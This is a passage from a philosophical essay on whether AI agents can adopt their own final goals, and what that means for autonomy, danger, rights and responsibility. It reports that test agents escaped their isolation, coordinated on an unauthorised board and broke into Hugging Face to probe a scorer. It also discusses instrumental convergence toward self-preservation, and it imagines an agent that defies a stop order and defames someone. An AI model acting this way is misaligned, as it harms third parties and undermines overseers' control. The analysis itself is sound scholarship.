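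If these tests showed that all of Eko's pursuits came from its training, that would explain why Eko has them, but wouldn't by itself show that Eko hasn't adopted them. A girl alone on a beach might also spell her name in stones, make a heart and invent a throwing game. She learned her letters at school, has seen hearts on birthday cards, and wouldn't set up pins if she had grown up somewhere without bowling. A different childhood would change her games, much as swapping Claude for Kimi changed Eko's, but people don't usually conclude that her games aren't her own. Samuel traced a machine's apparent intentions to its programmer, which is hard to do here because it is unlikely that anyone at Anthropic intended a memorial to a lost ring.

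Imitation doesn't rule out adopting a goal either. Callard's music student starts by copying people who already love the music. Her copying leads to a new final goal only if she later listens for reasons of her own, and it takes time to find out whether she does.

The island runs are good evidence that some agents invent goals in the ordinary sense, since nobody gave them a list that included juggling or clock faces. In the potion game, where there was a list, most models explored it less than people did. Neither experiment shows an agent revising a final goal. During the thirty hours, agent 12 didn't have to give up anything it had reason to keep in order to draw a butterfly, and nobody asked it to do anything else. An afternoon at the beach wouldn't show much about the girl's final goals either. Her parents would learn more from whether she still collects stones in November, when it is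 raining and her friends are at the cinema.

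## What the distinction means for machine autonomy

None of the agents on the simulated island revised a final goal. Many writers think this ability separates a person from a tool, and they draw conclusions from it about what machines are and how people should treat them. Four are common:

- A machine with no goals of its own is not autonomous.
- A machine with no goals of its own is not dangerous.
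- A machine that chose its own goals would be a person with rights.
- A machine can't be generally intelligent unless it chooses its own goals.

Here a machine has no goals of its own if everything it pursues is either an assigned goal or a means to one.

### Control, and a plan of one's own

The European Union's AI Act (2024) counts a machine as autonomous whether or not it chose its goals. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and works out from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions, for "explicit or implicit objectives". The Act's preamble describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which is operational autonomy. A program that has learned to rank job applicants for a bank fits the definition, and so would a hypothetical program that had chosen this goal itself. This makes sense in a law meant to protect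 people such as the applicants, because either program could cause them to lose the job.

In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on AI ethics, Wheeler asks how much autonomy a machine would need for people's worst fears to come true. He considers a superintelligent machine that generates goals radically different from humankind's. He argues that such a machine would have to arrive at its own "life-plan" and adapt it in light of experience and evidence. Self-driving cars and robot surgeons need only a milder autonomy, because people give them control only within a limited field.

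For Wheeler, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it controls itself. This doesn't require control over everything that affects it. A skilled footballer can't control the wind, but he can allow for it when he takes a free kick, and the kick is still under his control. To measure self-control, Wheeler starts with three questions from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

- How far has the agent's own experience shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour?
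- How far did those mechanisms organise themselves, instead of following a designer's plan? In one simulation, each bird stays near its neighbours, avoids bumping into them and matches their speed. A flock forms and steers around obstacles, although none of the three rules mentions a flock.
- How far can the agent reflect on the mechanisms and change them?

On this account, autonomy comes in degrees, and a machine with an assigned goal can have a good deal of it. For example, a delivery robot might learn the shortcuts in its town, detect that its way of planning routes fails when the schools let out, and revise it. It would be odd to say that this robot has no autonomy just because it never reevaluates its goal of delivering parcels.

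Wheeler thinks Boden's three questions leave out the life-plan, and someone who denies that the robot is autonomous can build on this. The robot is still following somebody else's plan, however well it does on the questions. Many people also follow somebody else's plan, such as a monk who has taken a vow of obedience and spends his days on tasks his abbot sets. But the monk chose his vow, and he could come to think it was a mistake and leave. The robot can't reconsider its deliveries in this way, so it lacks full autonomy even though it has plenty of operational autonomy.

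Wheeler is fairly hopeful that engineers could close the gap. He suggests asking whether a machine could add new beliefs, desires and values to the set that governs its behaviour. He cites work by Fay Niker and colleagues, who argue that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a technique that engineers already use. Deutsch's objection applies here, since Bayesian updating can weigh candidates but can't produce a new one. It is also better suited to beliefs than to desires. A woman may calculate a 90% chance that she would enjoy living by the sea, but she can't work out from that figure how much the enjoyment should count against living near her parents.

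### The break-in at Hugging Face

Deutsch thinks single-minded machines are not very dangerous because, he writes, the more narrowly someone's creativity is channelled, the worse it becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He is writing about people and future thinking machines, but the point should apply even more strongly to a program with no creativity. A machine that could think only about paper clips would presumably get stuck at the first obstacle its designers had not prepared it for. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) is also sceptical of the paper-clip story, and treats it as better evidence of people's intuitions and fears than of anything about AI.

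The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without any desires of its own. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark describes a wider version of the goal-preservation argument, in which almost any capable system with a goal will also try to stay switched on and gain resources. He writes that this takes only "competence aimed at a goal". This is a prediction, and the tendency may turn out weaker than the argument's supporters expect, but an event in July 2026 shows that part of the reasoning is sound.

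While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

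This looks like an instrumental goal. The agents' assigned goal was presumably to do well in the test, which gave them a reason to find out how it was marked. Levine reports that many of the agents also got the idea of attacking Hugging Face from another agent, but they could take it up because it seemed useful for the test.

The attack is harder to explain as a means to a high score because stealing the answers would have been more direct. The agents may have been curious about the scorer, or may have thought that stolen answers wouldn't count. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment in a properly sealed system with a mock Hugging Face and giving the agents the scoring rules at the start. If the agents then left the mock site alone, the original attack was a means. If they broke in anyway and continued after the test ended, the attack would look more like a goal in itself.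 METR's finding doesn't suggest this, though the reasons a model gives can be misleading.

Hugging Face suffered the same break-in on either reading. Harm of this kind can come about in four steps:

1. People assign an agent a goal.
2. The agent finds an action that would help it reach that goal.
3. The action would harm someone, and nothing else the agent pursues or obeys counts strongly enough against it.
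4. The barriers that people have set up fail to stop it.

The agent never needs a final goal of its own. People cause harm this way too. The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant*, a column on business leadership, gives the example of a call centre that rewards its staff for short calls, so they start cutting customers off, even if they have nothing against them.

The incident also counts against Deutsch's reason for reassurance, because the agents' isolation was an obstacle and they got round it. He could reply that hackers practise getting round barriers, so this was hardly an unforeseen difficulty for agents in a hacking test. But a machine doesn't have to overcome every kind of difficulty to do serious damage.

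In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They think little depends on whether a machine really "wants" anything, and say that whether a chess program wants to win depends on how the reader defines the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a machine really wants something affects what we should predict. The objection is partly right. If the agents broke in only to learn about the scorer, OpenAI could discourage a repeat by changing the test. If they had come to value breaking into things, they would probably try elsewhere, whatever the test was like. But this is a difference between instrumental and final goals, and we can look for it without first settling whether the agents are conscious.

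A machine can also do harm without having an unwanted goal. Wheeler describes a network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. When researchers altered a few details of some car pictures, too slightly for people to see, the network no longer recognised the cars. A vehicle with such a flaw could cause a crash while pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

Wheeler speculates that more autonomy might make machines safer. A machine that understood how its actions would affect sentient beings, and could revise its plans accordingly, might hold back in a situation its designers had never imagined. He acknowledges that the machine would also have to care about people. An agent that could question its orders could also question harmless ones.

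### Whether such a machine would be a person

Deutsch agrees with Popper that all explanations come from guessing and criticising the guesses. He concludes that anything able to think, whether a brain or a computer, must do it in fundamentally the same way. To understand a thinking entity, we would need ideas like culture, disobedience and morality, which don't help us understand a chess engine. He therefore calls all thinking entities "people", and says they should have full "human" rights and belong to the same culture as humans.

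This would strictly limit what engineers may build. Deutsch compares building a general intelligence with a compulsion to play chess to bringing up a child so that he is mentally unable to decide what to do with his life. He considers the two equally wrong, and thinks such a machine would be entitled to rebel. He exempts existing programs because he doesn't think they are damaged people. Giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may be weird, he says, but it doesn't harm Siri.

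Rights usually come with duties, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could punish a machine that can be copied. Deutsch answers that a court could fine a machine as it fines a human, and that copying is expensive because each running copy needs hardware and a share of the original's possessions. If a machine with £1 million made 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand would have £1,000. But making the copies share one vote would deny them full rights, while giving each copy its own vote would let a machine swing an election by copying itself. Deutsch doesn't say which he would choose.

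Many philosophers would object that rights depend on feeling, not on choosing goals. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk, but whether they can suffer. By this standard, a mouse has rights even though it never questions its goals, while a machine that revised its goals but felt nothing would not. Deutsch might answer that anyone who chooses a goal minds failing to reach it. That seems true of people, but we don't know whether it would be true of a machine.

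Babies are another reason not to treat the choice of goals as the whole basis of rights. A newborn can't revise a final goal, but people don't think she may be treated as a tool until she can. Deutsch's argument is consistent with this, since he claims that choosing one's own goals is enough for rights, not that it is necessary.

The claim is plausible only for a demanding kind of choice. The learning program IMAGINE could set itself the goal of growing a lamp, and nobody thinks that made it a person. If revising a final goal is what counts, we would also need a way to recognise it, and Deutsch admits that testing for disobedience is paradoxical. He imagines a school that teaches disobedience and has to give extra credit to pupils who don't turn up for the exam. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disobeyed in a sense, but apparently to do well on a test, which doesn't require revising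 a final goal.

### Hume, Kant and the optimiser

Deutsch also thinks a program can't be generally intelligent if someone else has fixed its goals. He writes that a general intelligence, unlike a chess engine, can seek a better goal under constraints it doesn't yet know.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd defends a similar view in "Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation", a 2026 essay in the magazine Aeon. She had heard a computer scientist say that language models are intelligent because they optimise and get better at it with experience. Mudd thinks this brings back Hume's picture of reason as the servant of desire, and she prefers Kant's. In a passage quoted in Science and Culture Today's *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (2026), she says that on Kant's view people can also use reason to ask whether a goal is "worthy of us".

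An optimiser can't evaluate its own target, because it needs the target to tell better from worse. This is nearly true by definition. But it doesn't follow that a machine produced by optimisation can only optimise. For example, natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but it produced humans, some of whom choose to be celibate.

Mudd also contrasts a mechanical being, whose prior states push it forward, with a rational one, which can act for the sake of a future it imagines and proposes. But a chess engine examines positions that have never occurred in any game and acts to bring one about, so imagining something new can't be the whole difference. Mudd also needs the rational being to have originated its aim, which leads to the same regress that everyone else faces. A woman who sets out to repair a friendship, one of Mudd's examples, has prior states too, such as missing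 her friend.

In a short commentary that shares its title with Mudd's essay, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, Downes (2026) praises her account of the two philosophers but disagrees with her, pointing out that she leaves out Hume's moral sense. Hume thought that people approve of some aims and disapprove of others by feeling, so they can judge an end even if reason alone can't. A follower of Hume can therefore agree with Mudd that a mere optimiser is missing something, but would say that it lacks a feeling about its goal rather than a kind of reason.

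Kant's view of freedom needn't rule out machine autonomy, either. Another essay in Aeon agrees with him and with Hegel, a later German philosopher, that freedom makes people unique, but it proposes breaking freedom down into its parts to recreate it in machines.

Perhaps the strongest objection to Mudd and Deutsch is that they treat intelligence as one thing. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject models that place all intelligence on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman abilities in others. If so, a machine could be very bad at judging its goals and still outdo people at most other things. It would be just as useful and dangerous whether or not we called it generally intelligent.

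Asking which tasks require a new goal is more informative. In 1938 Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes to fight polio. An effective vaccine arrived in 1955, and three years later the charity turned to birth defects. If a machine had run the charity with the sole goal of ending polio in America, it would soon have had nothing left to do. If its goal had been to protect children's health, it could have turned to birth defects without revising its goal.

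So a machine given a broad goal often doesn't need the ability to choose a new one. This weakens the claim that general intelligence requires that ability. But someone has to decide what the broad goal means in practice, and if the machine decides, it becomes harder to say whose goal it is pursuing.

### Who answers for a goal

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to manage her flats. She tells it to turn away every applicant with children, and it does. She gave it the goal, so she is responsible for the result, as she would be if she had given the same order to a human manager. The company that made the agent may share the blame if it sold her a product that carries out such orders without objection.

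Now suppose the landlord tells the agent only to keep the flats full and the rent coming in. It finds in her records that families have paid late more often, and begins to turn them away. In the AI Act's terms, this was an implicit objective, because nobody stated it. The landlord could have ruled it out in one sentence. The maker could have foreseen that landlords would give vague instructions and that rent records would lead the agent to reject families. Both are partly to blame, and more of the blame belongs to whichever could more easily have foreseen and prevented the problem. A record of the instructions and of how the agent interpreted them would help, since a rejected family can't tell whether the landlord asked for families to be turned away.

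Sometimes nobody has thought about the goal. The Philippine Star warns that when an organisation stops examining its objectives, they become defaults, such as growth or speed, that no one selected. If the agent came with "maximise income" already switched on and the landlord never looked at the setting, the agent's maker still assigned the goal.

An adopted goal is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent starts writing to newspapers about damp in the city's housing. The letters bring in no rent, and the agent keeps sending them after the landlord tells it to stop. One letter falsely accuses another landlord of a crime.

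If a human manager did this, the landlord might have a defence. In an English case of 1834, the judge said that a master isn't liable for a servant who is "on a frolic of his own". The injured man can then sue the servant. But an AI agent owns nothing, and Wheeler argues that even a self-driving car, which makes life-and-death decisions, isn't the kind of agent anyone can blame. He lists the owners, designers, engineers and safety driver as candidates for blame, and doubts that one rule will suit every case. If the landlord and the maker could both excuse themselves by saying that the agent chose the goal, the man it accused would have nobody to sue. Makers would also have a motive to blame every bad result on a goal the agent chose.

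AI agents are better compared to dogs than to servants. If a dog kills a farmer's sheep, the farmer expects the dog's owner to pay for them, even though nobody told the dog to chase them. Likewise, the people who build and run AI agents should be responsible for the goals the agents adopt, at least while the agents can't be held responsible themselves.

If Deutsch is right about thinking machines, this would eventually change. A machine that was a person could own money, defend itself in court and pay a fine. Its makers could then become less responsible for it, as parents do when a child grows up. But a company can't fairly blame a machine for its choices while keeping it as property.

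The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to do well in the test that OpenAI had given them, so they were not on a frolic in this sense. OpenAI is therefore morally responsible for what they did, although nobody there had asked for the attack. Legal responsibility is a separate matter.

Where an agent may pursue its own ideas matters as much as who bears the consequences. Cloos and colleagues, who ran the island experiment, acknowledge that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They compare an agent to a child, who should be free to explore in some settings and do as she is told in others. They think an agent should not improvise when it controls a car on the road or a robot in a factory. They want agents to play in safe settings with extra monitoring and containment, which is why they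 recorded everything that happened on their island.

This seems sensible, but it depends on the containment working. OpenAI's agents were also meant to be isolated, and having a set task should have made their behaviour easier to predict than play. Anyone who lets an agent choose its own activities should therefore assume that it may find a way out, and be ready to answer for what it does outside.
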